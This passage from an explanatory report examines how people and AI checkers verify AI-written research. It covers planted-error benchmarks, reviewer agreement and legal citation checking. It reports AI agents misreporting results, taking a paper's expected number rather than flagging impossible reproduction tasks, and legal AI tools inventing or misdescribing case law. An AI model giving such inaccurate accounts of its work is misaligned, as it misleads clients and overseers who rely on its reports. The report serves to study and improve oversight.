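Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) built part of the test needed in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They took 15 preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all newer than the training data of every model they used, and inserted 357 errors at three levels of severity. The AI reviewers also read a clean copy of each paper so the team could measure false alarms. The highest detection rates were 71 per cent in astrophysics and 81 per cent in machine learning, and for most systems fewer than 10 per cent of the objections to clean copies were false.

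One of their results favours automated checkers, which can look beyond the paper. In astrophysics, the only system that had to retrieve the cited works found 47 per cent of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 27 per cent. The advantage disappeared in machine learning, perhaps because that literature was already in the models' training data. A checker that can search historical records might likewise discover that an election never took place, if it checks.

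But Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately limited their benchmark to objective errors with a definite location in the text. To settle the disagreement about premises, researchers would have to insert premise errors into studies, such as an unsuitable comparison group, a measure that doesn't capture the concept, or an outcome that doesn't serve the client's purpose. Each study's author could rewrite it around the false premise so that nothing looks out of place. The studies would have to be unpublished, so that no model could have seen the original or a correction.

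Human specialists and AI checkers would then review the same papers, some altered and some sound, without knowing which or how many had errors. Toda's models received a hint about which part to examine, but neither group should receive one here. Judges would not know whether an objection came from a person or a machine, and would credit it only if it identified the wrong premise and explained why it was wrong. They would also count the false objections to sound papers.

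The test would need far more than four papers. Suppose the specialists find 60 per cent of the premise errors and the AI checkers find 40 per cent. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in five with 20 altered papers for each group, but only about one time in 200 with 100 for each group.

In a second round, the reviewers should also receive the client's brief, the agent's prompt, the data and the logs. If AI checkers found as many errors in the finished papers as the specialists did, with no more false alarms, there would be little reason to reserve this task for people. If specialists found errors that every AI checker missed, the case for human review would be much stronger. If both groups missed most of the errors until they saw the other records, reviewing finished papers would be the wrong safeguard for either group to rely on.

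The test should also include some errors that nobody planted. Authors sometimes discover a mistake in their own work months before they publish a correction. If they contributed such papers to the test before announcing the mistake, the reviewers would be tested on errors that no model could have seen described.

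## How reliable human judges are, and what they need

That test is still a proposal. The closest large experiment gave people tasks with clearer answers than finding a false premise. For *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results of a published social science paper, find coding errors and propose two robustness checks.

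### People with and without ChatGPT

Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. People in AI-led teams had to work entirely through ChatGPT. They were not allowed to read the paper or look at its data and code, and they could run only code that ChatGPT gave them.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams (researchers) | 33 (92) | 35 (93) | 35 (103) |
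| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Reported running two good checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

ChatGPT's help made no measurable difference to reproduction or robustness checks, but the AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could change the result) as the human-only teams. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006 after adjusting for differences between events and teams). But the counts varied enormously between teams, and the human-only teams that used Stata, a statistics program, found significantly more major errors than any other group, so the gap may be smaller with other software.

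A robustness check counted as good only if it addressed whether the paper's empirical strategy was credible. This was the closest the experiment came to testing premises. Every human-only and AI-assisted team proposed at least one good check, as did 29 of the 35 AI-led teams.

Even the human-only teams, each with three researchers and a working day, missed most of the known errors. Across all teams, the average share missed was 85 per cent. AI-led teams missed 15 percentage points more than human-only teams, and AI-assisted teams missed 4 points more, though the 4-point difference could easily be chance. These figures imply that human-only teams missed about 78 per cent. They might have done better with more at stake, since their only reward was co-authorship, which they received however well they did.

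### Whether the gap remains

The experiment took place between February and November 2024 and used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the 37 per cent figure is weak evidence about current agents. Brodeur and colleagues call the figure a lower bound even for that time, because a purpose-built system could have used better prompts and made many attempts in parallel.

Newer agents are much better at reproduction. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested two of them on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Opus 4.6, working in Claude Code, got 93 per cent of the tasks right and reproduced 78 per cent of the papers in full. GPT-5.3-Codex got 62 per cent of the tasks right and reproduced 36 per cent of the papers in full. Nearly all the tasks came from results that the team had already reproduced three times by running the original code, and no people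 attempted the tasks for comparison. The better agent had probably closed most of the gap with people in reproduction, but nobody has measured this directly. Kohler and colleagues found that agents can often recover published estimates even without the original code.

It is harder to tell what has happened to the gap in finding errors. The best AI reviewer in Litvak's test found 71 of 100 planted errors, but those errors were in different papers and of different kinds from the coding errors in the 2024 experiment. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) quotes a study by Serafin Grundl in which AI reviewers ranked whole analyses by three AI agents above those by human researchers, whichever model did the reviewing. The reviewers' agreement is less persuasive because AI judges share many of the same mistakes.

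None of these later studies tested whether a person who works with a better model finds more errors or fewer.

### What peer reviewers find

The usual human baseline is an older experiment at the *BMJ*, a medical journal. As *Keep calm and carry on* describes it, researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent the papers to more than 600 of the journal's reviewers. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 to 3.0 of the major errors, depending on the paper, or about 30 per cent. The worst AI reviewer in Litvak's test also found 30 per cent. The two tests used different fields and errors, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think an ordinary referee finds more errors than a current AI reviewer.

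Referees also work quickly. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of earlier trials, reports that *BMJ* reviewers spent about two hours on a paper. In the 2024 experiment, human-only teams that found a major error took an average of 110 minutes to find the first one, by which time many referees would be finishing their reports.

A paper's conclusion can affect how carefully referees read the rest. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* summarises a 2010 trial by Emerson and colleagues, who sent reviewers one of two versions of an invented paper that differed only in whether the study had found an effect. Reviewers noticed an average of 0.41 errors in the version that reported an effect and 0.85 in the version that didn't. They also scored the methods higher in the version that reported an effect, 8.24 against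 7.53, although the methods sections were identical.

### How far experts agree

In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the figure would have been 75 per cent. The committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, but whether a paper was accepted still depended heavily on which committee read it.

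Kim and colleagues also asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some came from the original human reviewers and others from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Two scientists independently rated the criticisms of 27 papers. They agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 60 per cent of the time on whether it was significant, marginal or not worth making.

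The scientists look much less reliable when measured by Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and was only 0.28 for correctness. Most of the criticisms were correct, so two raters would often agree even without reading carefully. If each independently called 89 per cent of them correct, they would agree by chance 0.89² + 0.11² = 80 per cent of the time. The scientists' agreement was only about 6 percentage points higher, out of a possible 20. High overall agreement can therefore hide poor agreement on the few criticisms that are wrong.

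The lower agreement on significance matters more for checking AI research. Two specialists can usually settle whether a paper omits a control variable. They find it harder to agree on whether the omission is serious enough to reject the paper, or whether the paper's outcome serves the client's purpose. Some of that disagreement is legitimate, as it is among lawyers, so a single judge's verdict on such a question should not count as a measurement.

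### When the machine answers first

The 2024 experiment gives only limited support to the idea that AI-assisted teams did poorly at finding major errors because of over-reliance, meaning that they accepted fluent answers instead of looking for themselves. If reliance on ChatGPT were the problem, the teams that used it least should have found the most errors, but they found fewer than the heavier users, although the difference could be due to chance. Teams may also have lost time writing prompts and sorting through the replies.

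Brodeur and colleagues later held focus groups with 25 participants. AI-assisted participants described giving ChatGPT small tasks, such as routine code, while keeping control of the reasoning. AI-led participants described prompt fatigue, an overconfident model and long attempts to fix its code. All 25 already knew the experiment's results, which may have affected what they remembered.

The clearest evidence that seeing the answer can spoil a check comes from AI agents. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues tested two agents on a set of tasks that included ten made impossible by missing data or code. Claude Code correctly called every one of these impossible when it didn't have the published paper, but only 63 per cent of the time when it could read the paper, because it tended to take the expected number from the text. Codex fell from 100 to 90 per cent. Access to the paper slightly improved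 both agents' results over all the tasks, so the overall score alone would have hidden the problem.

People can write their own review before reading the machine's, so that they don't see its answer first. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* describes a planned trial with 50 students from one laboratory. The students will submit reviews that they can't change afterward. Half will then receive AI feedback, while the other half continue alone for the same length of time. The trial should show whether the feedback adds anything to a person's own view, but it won't show what happens when the feedback comes first, because no group will receive it before writing a review.

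Users' opinions of AI reviews are a poor substitute for such trials. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, an AI conference, in which AI reviewed every submission in less than 24 hours. In an optional survey with 5,834 responses, people preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But they might have rated a fluent review just as highly if it had missed a false premise.

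### What a judge needs

A judge first needs a statement of the objective, written before the work began. Direct evidence for this is thin, because none of the experiments described here gave the client's brief to some judges and withheld it from others. But in the training example, only such a statement could have shown that the minister wanted people in work rather than higher average earnings.

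There is better evidence that judges need to know the setting of a study. Arthur, in *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, distinguishes a study error, which statistical analysis can detect, from a "mental model error" in the knowledge and beliefs behind the study. Koyama caught a mental model error when he wondered whether the Ottoman Empire had held an election in 1918. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers often made incorrect criticisms because they lacked knowledge of a subfield's usual methods. A judge should know statistics as well as the place and period, since *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* reports that editors tend to give higher ratings to reviewers with a background in statistics or epidemiology.

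The judge also needs the data, the code, the prompt and a record of every run. Without the prompt, a reader of the immigration experiment could not have known that the user had asked for support. The AI-led teams in the 2024 experiment, who could not look at the data or code themselves, found the fewest errors, though their dependence on an old model probably explains much of that.

Before reading the AI's conclusion, the judge should write down what comparison would answer the question and what size of effect would be believable. Emerson's trial is the best evidence for this precaution, but it tested the effect of a positive result, not the effect of hiding results.

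A second judge should work independently, because people notice different things. Kim and colleagues found that one human reviewer raised only 26 per cent of the points that another made about the same paper. If two judges each find 30 per cent of the errors independently, together they find about half.

Adding a person contributes more variety than adding another AI reviewer. When one criticism was taken from each of two AI reviewers, the pair made the same point 21 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for two people. List length explains part of that gap, because each shared point is a larger fraction of the possible pairs when lists are short. If two people make nine criticisms each and share two, 2 of the 81 possible pairs match (2.5 per cent). If two AI reviewers make four each and share three, 3 of 16 match (19 per cent). The AI reviewers in this example still share three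 quarters of their points, while the people share less than a quarter. One AI reviewer alongside two people is a sensible combination, since about a quarter of the AI criticisms were points no human had raised, and most of those were correct.

Judges need enough time to use all this material. The *BMJ* figures suggest that two hours is too little, and the 2024 experiment suggests that even a day may not be enough.

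Finally, human judges need the authority to reject the work. In the experiment with human gates, failures fell partly because the judges refused some of the work. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents kept adding caveats to the same flawed project because nothing forced them to stop.

### One study, step by step

Suppose a regional government gives students over 16 a free bus pass in ten districts. It asks an AI research agent whether the pass has raised college enrolment. Two judges check the agent's study before the government decides whether to extend the scheme.

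| What the judges need | The question they ask | An answer that stops the project |
|---|---|---|
| A prior objective | What did the government say the pass was for? | To help students finish their courses, which the study does not measure |
| Their own view first | What comparison would answer the question, and how large an effect is believable? | The agent's comparison lacks something essential that the data cannot supply |
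| Knowledge of the setting | What else changed in those districts that year? | Something that would raise enrolment by itself |
| Data and records | What did the prompt ask for, and what did the agent run but leave out? | The logs are missing, or the unreported runs contradict the paper |
| An independent second judge | Does someone who has not seen the first judge's notes accept the comparison? | No, and the evidence does not settle the disagreement |
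| Time | Have the judges read everything they needed? | No, so the study remains unchecked |
| Authority | Will the government hold back the study if the judges reject it? | No, so the check is only for show |

The government's brief names enrolment, so the study passes the first step. Before opening the results, the first judge writes that a pass worth a few pounds a week might raise enrolment by one or two percentage points. The agent reports four points, the difference between a five-point rise in the districts with the pass and a one-point rise elsewhere.

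The estimate is larger than the judge expected, so she looks at the districts separately. Enrolment rose by 1 point in six of them and by 11 points in the other four, which gives the average of 5 if the districts are the same size:

(6 × 1 + 4 × 11) / 10 = 5

She knows the region and remembers that those four districts opened new colleges that September. The agent's files contain nothing about college openings, so reanalyzing them would not have revealed this. Without the four districts, the estimate is 1 − 1 = 0. The project stops at the third step.

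The judges should not report that the pass failed, because it may have helped students reach the new colleges. They ask the agent to find districts that opened a college without introducing the pass. If enrolment rose by 11 points there too, the pass probably added little.

### Fourteen years of checking

If such a check takes one judge three working days per paper, checking 1,000 papers takes 3,000 days, or about 14 person-years at 220 days a year. Adding a second judge for every paper raises the total to about 27 person-years.

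Even less demanding checks are expensive. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 per study reproduced across ten leading economics journals, and about $750 per article for the data editor's work at the American Economic Association. At those rates, reproducing the results of 1,000 papers would cost between $365,000 and $750,000, without any check of the papers' premises. *PaperRepro* (2026) mentions one project that needed 347 researchers to reproduce 110 papers.

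AI agents can produce papers faster than people can review them. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) ran agents on optimisation theory and physical science, using subscriptions costing $800 a month. Within a few weeks they had material for 45 potential papers, including 22 complete drafts, and they estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major error in the part they had checked. In some of these fields, machine-checkable proofs can replace part of the review, but economists do not have that help.

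### Sampling and triage

Checking a random sample can show whether a whole collection is trustworthy. If 5 per cent of the papers contained a serious premise error, a random sample of 60 would include none of them only 0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6 per cent of the time. Finding no such errors in 60 papers would therefore be good evidence that the rate is below 5 per cent, and would take 180 days instead of 3,000 for the whole collection.

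That calculation holds only if the judges find every error. If they find 60 per cent, the same clean sample only supports an error rate below about 8 per cent (5 / 0.6). If they find 30 per cent, like the *BMJ* reviewers, the limit is about 17 per cent. Anyone who relies on sampling should first measure the judges' recall with seeded premise errors. Sampling also doesn't identify which of the unread papers are wrong.

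Triage can start with automated checkers, which reject papers with invented references or code that does not run. It is safer to choose among the remaining papers by their intended use than by the checker's confidence scores, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found unreliable. If 50 of the 1,000 papers might affect a decision, two judges could check all of them in 300 person-days. Checking a random sample of 60 as well would bring the total to 480 person-days, or a little over two person-years.

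The other 890 or so papers would stay online in the meantime, and other agents may cite them. They would need a visible label marking their premises as unchecked.

Triage may also have to limit how much a judge reads. Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* quotes Soumaya Keynes of the *Financial Times*, who worries less about obvious rubbish than about good papers with so many appendices and robustness checks that they overwhelm even the most dedicated referee. Journals could require a short list of the assumptions the main result depends on, showing where in the data or documents each one is supported.

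### Charging for submissions

Journals could make authors pay for some of the checking. If submission is free, an author can send in every paper an agent produces and leave the referees to find the good ones. A flat fee discourages this, but it also discourages careful researchers with small budgets.

A refundable deposit would better distinguish authors who submit sound papers from those who submit flawed ones. Suppose a journal takes $1,500 per paper and returns it unless the judges find a serious error. If judges find every such error, an author whose papers are sound 95 per cent of the time would lose an average of $75 per paper. An author would lose an average of $1,260 if 84 per cent of their papers had severe errors, the rate the AI verifier reported for the Zurich papers.

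If a journal kept the deposits that authors forfeit, it would profit from finding fault, so someone else should hold the money. An author should lose the deposit only for a specific error that others can confirm. Experts agree fairly well on whether a criticism is correct, but the NeurIPS experiments suggest that if the deposit were tied to acceptance, getting it back would depend partly on luck.

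### Whether verification becomes the scarce resource

Some economists expect the same imbalance throughout the economy. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* describes a model by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu in which AI makes work cheap to produce but not to judge. Output then grows faster than anyone can check it, and firms that can take responsibility for what their systems produce gain an advantage. Catalini and his co-authors warn that using AI to check AI is a "tempting shortcut", because systems with the same assumptions can reinforce each other's errors.

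Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Of those who save time with AI, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. On those figures, most of them still save time overall.

The argument is strongest for checking that machines do badly. Checking code and references is quickly becoming easier, so it is unlikely to stay scarce. Finding false premises may also become easier if checkers improve, and Gusev and Bernal Neira advise institutions to decide now what they would do if AI review became as reliable as expert review. The shortage also depends on demand. A paper that nobody uses does not need 14 years' worth of anyone's attention, and an institution can reduce the shortage by commissioning fewer studies.

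### Where future judges come from

People usually learn to judge research by doing it. A junior economist who has spent weeks merging badly labelled files knows what can go wrong in a merge. Catalini calls the loss of such work to AI the "missing junior loop". Murray cites a fall of about 16 per cent in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI, though that figure includes many jobs outside research, and AI may not explain all of the fall.

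Short courses are unlikely to replace experience. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training did not improve their reports, although the results varied widely. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* suggests longer programmes and calibrating reviewers on test papers to measure how well they identify problems.

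Trainees who checked test papers with errors planted in their premises would promptly learn what they missed, which referees rarely do. Trainees should write their own assessment before seeing an AI checker's, for the same reason judges should. Checking forty such papers at three days each would take 120 days, more than half a working year. An employer who can have a machine check the same papers for a few dollars has little reason to pay for this training, so universities and research funders would probably have to.

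## Legal research, where competent judges may disagree about the answer

Two lawyers can read the same cases, make no mistakes and still give a client opposite advice about what a statute means. They may never find out who is right, whereas new data might settle a dispute between economists. Someone checking an AI-written legal memorandum therefore can't always mark its conclusion right or wrong. They can still check the smaller claims the conclusion rests on, many of which have right answers, and whether the memorandum makes clear how uncertain the rest is.

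### Six layers of a legal claim

Lawyers in common-law countries such as the United States often argue from precedent, earlier court decisions that later courts follow. Such an argument has six layers, and a failure in any one can defeat it.

| Layer | What a database can settle | What a reader has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The decision exists | Nearly everything, if its coverage is complete | Whether a case it lacks is invented or only missing |
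| It supports the stated point | Whether a quotation is exact | Whether the passage is the court's ruling or its summary of one side's argument |
| It is still in force | Whether a later court overruled it or the legislature amended the statute | Whether the change affects this point |
| It binds this court | Which court decided it | Whether that court needed the point to reach its decision |
| Its facts are alike enough | Which other cases have similar facts | Which differences matter |
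| The argument is better than its rival | Which decisions favour the other side | Which argument is stronger |

The Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs the free database CourtListener, offers a lookup tool for the first layer. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that the tool covers more than 18 million citations but does not test whether a case supports the point it is cited for. Lawyers find out whether a decision is still in force by using a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated it. The established citators require a subscription, and the Free Law Project is still building a free one. For catching weak arguments, Hicks recommends only a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

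Gaps in databases make it hard to check even whether a cited case exists. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested AI checkers on excerpts that included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in the US database CourtListener had failed to find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 66 per cent of them as errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5, which more often looked elsewhere, reported 25 per cent. Canada has a free database with nearly all court decisions since 2001, so a failed search there is much better evidence that a case is invented.

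### An exact quotation that leads to the wrong advice

In an invented example, a landlord asks an AI research agent whether she owes a penalty for returning a tenant's deposit late. The tenancy ended on 1 March, and she posted a cheque 20 days later. The agent finds a 2015 decision of the state's highest court and exactly quotes its ruling that a landlord who posts the deposit within 30 days owes no penalty. It tells her she owes nothing.

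The 2015 decision is real, it binds the local court, its facts are almost identical and no later court has overruled it. It correctly interpreted the statute as it then stood, but in 2021 the legislature cut the deadline from 30 days to 14, so she was six days late.

A citator that follows only court decisions might not warn that a statute was amended after a court interpreted it. A program could catch this by comparing the date of the decision with the date of the latest amendment. It would also flag many older decisions that the amendment did not affect, so someone would have to read both versions of the statute.

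Now suppose she posted the cheque on day 13 and it arrived on day 16. The 2015 court held that posting a cheque counts as returning the deposit, and the amendment did not change the word "return". Her lawyer can argue that the legislature knew about the ruling and chose to keep it. The tenant's lawyer can reply that the legislature wanted tenants to have their money sooner, which a cheque in the post does not achieve. Both arguments are reasonable, and searching a database cannot settle which is right.

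Although competent judges may disagree about the answer, a checker can still confirm that the agent found the amendment, reported the tenant's argument and described the outcome as uncertain. If the agent told the landlord she was certain to win, its advice was faulty even if a court later rules in her favour.

### Tests of legal research tools

Commercial legal tools search a database for relevant documents and give them to a language model, which writes an answer. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested vendors' claims that this method avoided invented answers. They preregistered 202 questions and put them to two tools from Thomson Reuters and one from LexisNexis. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

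Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on a third of the questions, and the other two tools on more than a sixth. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65 per cent accurately. Many of the mistakes were above the first layer. One answer from Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the US Supreme Court had decided in a case, and another stated that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court, which it has no power to do. Lexis+ AI presented a rule as current law and cited the decision that had abolished it.

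These results are now dated, but later tests found other weaknesses. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested legal research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the American states. The answer key came from a survey that takes government attorneys more than six months to compile. Westlaw's survey tool got 58 per cent right and Lexis+ AI got 64 per cent. Answering yes every time would have scored 50 per cent. STARA, a research tool that some of the team helped build, scored 83 per cent.

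The team then checked STARA's apparent mistakes against the statutes and found that the attorneys had often missed a provision. Correcting the answer key raised STARA's score to 92 per cent, a change of roughly 150 answers. The team did not recheck the commercial tools' mistakes, so their scores might also rise if it did. One correction shows that even a yes-or-no question can require interpretation. The attorneys had not listed Minnesota among the states that let unemployed people start a business while drawing benefits, but Afane and colleagues counted a Minnesota programme that they considered functionally equivalent.

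*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on a harder task. Practising attorneys wrote 413 open-ended questions and listed what a correct answer to each must contain, an average of about nine items. The agents could search the web and CourtListener. An answer passed only if it contained every item and all its cited sources were valid. The best of the 13 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9 per cent of the questions, although it earned 85 per cent of the available marks. Without search tools, it passed on 8.7 per cent. All 13 models came out between February and June 2026, so newer ones may do better.

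Only about 6 per cent of the failed answers failed on sources alone, and the others lacked something the attorneys considered essential. The models' average pass rate was about 27 per cent, and in another 4.3 per cent of runs the answer contained every required item but had an invalid source. Questions with several or conflicting authorities had a pass rate of 20.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the rest. Questions about whether a rule was still in force were no harder than average.

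A legal brief can also fail as advocacy even when every citation in it is correct. Hicks describes research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

### AI systems that check citations

Liu and colleagues also measured how well AI systems find errors in legal writing. They took excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and added errors to half of them, such as invented cases and altered quotations. GPT-5 found 84 per cent of the errors in the whole test, but only 41 per cent of the errors it reported were real. For Claude Code with Opus 4.8, 76 per cent of the reported errors were real, but it found only 63 per cent of the errors.

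GPT-5 found 95 per cent of the altered quotations but only 53 per cent of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. It also found 83 per cent of the false descriptions of what a court had decided. That figure may overstate its ability, because many of those descriptions came from a set in which 258 of 300 were false, and a checker that flags nearly everything would find most of the errors in such a set while raising few false alarms.

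In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) made the models' task easier by giving them the text of the cited source. When he replaced the right case with an unrelated one, the models detected the error at least 93 per cent of the time. When he kept the case and changed only the page, they detected between 37 and 61 per cent of the errors in court opinions. They tended to accept a page on the right topic even if it did not support the claim. A wrong page number is often harmless, but the same tendency would lead a model to accept a real case that does not support the argument.

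### How far legal experts agree

These tests depend on people who decide what counts as a correct answer, and three of the teams measured how often those people agreed.

| Study | What the experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Whether 48 AI answers were accurate, incomplete or hallucinated | 85.4% (kappa 0.77) |
| Drozdov and colleagues | Whether AI answers contained required items, 341 judgements | 83.4% (kappa 0.64) |
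| Verma | Whether a citation supported the point | All three analysts agreed on 9 of 10 from court opinions and 8 of 10 from briefs |

This is good agreement for difficult reading, but the tasks were chosen or defined to have clear answers. Drozdov and colleagues included only questions with answers objective enough for attorneys to agree on. They excluded strategy, advice to clients and judgement under uncertainty, where attorneys would probably disagree more.

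Even on those questions, the three attorneys who graded the answers often split. If 83.4 per cent is the agreement between pairs of attorneys, as the team's table of results has it, the share of items *x* on which one attorney disagreed with the other two follows from the fact that only one pair in three agrees on a split item:

1 − (2/3) × *x* = 0.834, so *x* ≈ 0.25

On a quarter of the items, therefore, one of the three attorneys was outvoted. The team used GPT-5.4 to grade the full benchmark because it agreed with the majority of attorneys 87.4 per cent of the time, a rate they describe as better than the human baseline. However, the majority is a steadier standard than a single colleague. By the formula above, the average attorney agreed with the majority about 92 per cent of the time, though this figure is higher because the attorney's own vote counts towards the majority.

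Experts' preferences are weaker evidence than their grades. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a contract law study in which law professors compared AI answers with other professors' answers and generally preferred the AI's. They judged which answer would be better for students, not which was correct. The study did not test whether lawyers notice mistakes in AI research when a client depends on it.

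### Invented citations in court

The best-known AI error in law is citing a case that does not exist, which a New York court penalised in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of decisions about such errors. It contained 712 decisions worldwide in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

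The total is still growing, but more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He has logged 117 so far in the fourth quarter, a pace that would bring the quarter's total to about 200, though the database may not yet include some recent decisions. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and he does not consider the number of cases large.

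Liu and colleagues give some reason to doubt that better models explain the decline in 2026. They gave eight successive ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting tasks. The share of citations that were invented or had the wrong case name fell from around 25 per cent in early models to 1.2 per cent in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6 per cent with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, though, so newer models may still have contributed to the decline. Lawyers may also have started to look up citations before filing them.

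Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because it includes mainly decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings passed without comment. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a legal scholar's warning that the risks in litigation now extend beyond invented material.

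### How courts verify without an answer key

Courts have to decide contested questions without an answer key. They rely on a procedure that gives several people a reason and an opportunity to find fault.

Opposing counsel is the first of these. In the deposit example, the tenant's lawyer would look for anything that undermines the 2015 decision and probably find the amendment within minutes. This check works less well if the other side has no lawyer. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* summarises an analysis in which 60 per cent of the American cases involved people representing themselves. When neither the author nor the opponent checks a filing, the work falls to clerks and judges, who have many other cases.

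Judges usually give public reasons for important rulings, so the losing side can identify the step it disputes and appeal. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an example from October 2026 involving a federal judge in Mississippi who had issued a temporary order against a state law on teaching about diversity. The order cited a nonexistent decision, quoted invented legislative text and relied on statements from fictitious people. The court blamed a clerk's use of AI and called the errors clerical. The Fifth Circuit, the regional appeals court, cancelled the injunction in the case and assigned a different judge.

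The appeal corrected the problem, but the case also shows that courts can make such errors themselves. Appeals cost money, and many losing parties never appeal. The highest court's decision is final because no other court can reverse it, so finality does not prove that the court's interpretation was the best one.

Sanctions give lawyers a reason to check before they file. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database. Of these, 116 included a professional sanction, and where courts ordered payment, the median amount was $3,000. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a revised filing removed invented cases but kept the statements of law they were supposed to support. The court held that this was not a correction and called it a cover-up.

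The duties that sanctions enforce mostly concern whether citations are real and accurate. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a proposal by the State Bar of California to make lawyers verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A Texas proposal would make anyone who signs a filing vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Neither proposal would require lawyers to guarantee that their argument is the better one, since one side has to lose a contested case.

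### Memoranda and articles that no court reads

Most of these safeguards apply only if someone files the work in court. The landlord may read the agent's memorandum, refuse to pay and hear nothing more because the tenant does not know about the 14-day deadline. The tenant's lawyer, if there is one, never sees the memorandum. No judge has to give reasons for accepting it, and no court can penalise its author for a careless citation. A mistake in it may go unnoticed unless a dispute arises years later.

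A scholarly article is at least public, but nobody has to respond to it. If it proposes a new reading of a statute, years may pass before a court considers the question, and the court may never mention the article. Editors can look up the references, as they can in any field, but that doesn't show whether the proposed reading is sound.

A client can recreate part of the procedure. A lawyer or AI agent, given the same documents, could write the strongest case against the memorandum, and an independent lawyer could then decide whether the original advice still holds. An AI opponent would cost little and might find the 2021 amendment, but if it ran on the same model as the first agent, it could also miss the same authority. The independent lawyer would need time and the power to reject the advice, as does anyone who judges AI research.

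### How much legal error can anyone check?

One view is that most harmful errors occur in the parts of legal research that have right answers. Many clients ask routine questions, such as how many days they have to return a deposit, and an outdated rule can cost them money even if the reasoning is excellent. Legal Reader summarises an analysis that supports this view. Of 3,609 documented errors, 53 per cent were invented citations and 20 per cent were false quotations, so lookups and text searches could have caught nearly three quarters. Another 26 per cent were misdescriptions of real cases, which a careful reader could often have caught.

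The opposing view is that these errors concern the easy part of legal work. People tend to need a good lawyer when the answer is unclear and depends on which facts a judge considers important and what purpose the judge reads into the statute. Better databases will not settle whether the landlord's cheque was late, because that depends partly on how one weighs fair warning to landlords against prompt payment to tenants.

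The documented errors cannot show which view is right, because they include only the errors that somebody noticed. Suppose that courts and opponents notice 90 per cent of invented cases but only 30 per cent of misdescribed ones. For every 100 documented errors, the 53 invented cases would then imply a total of about 59, and the 26 misdescriptions a total of about 87. Misdescription would be the more common error, even though it is documented less often. The benchmarks have a different bias, since they exclude questions on which attorneys could not agree.

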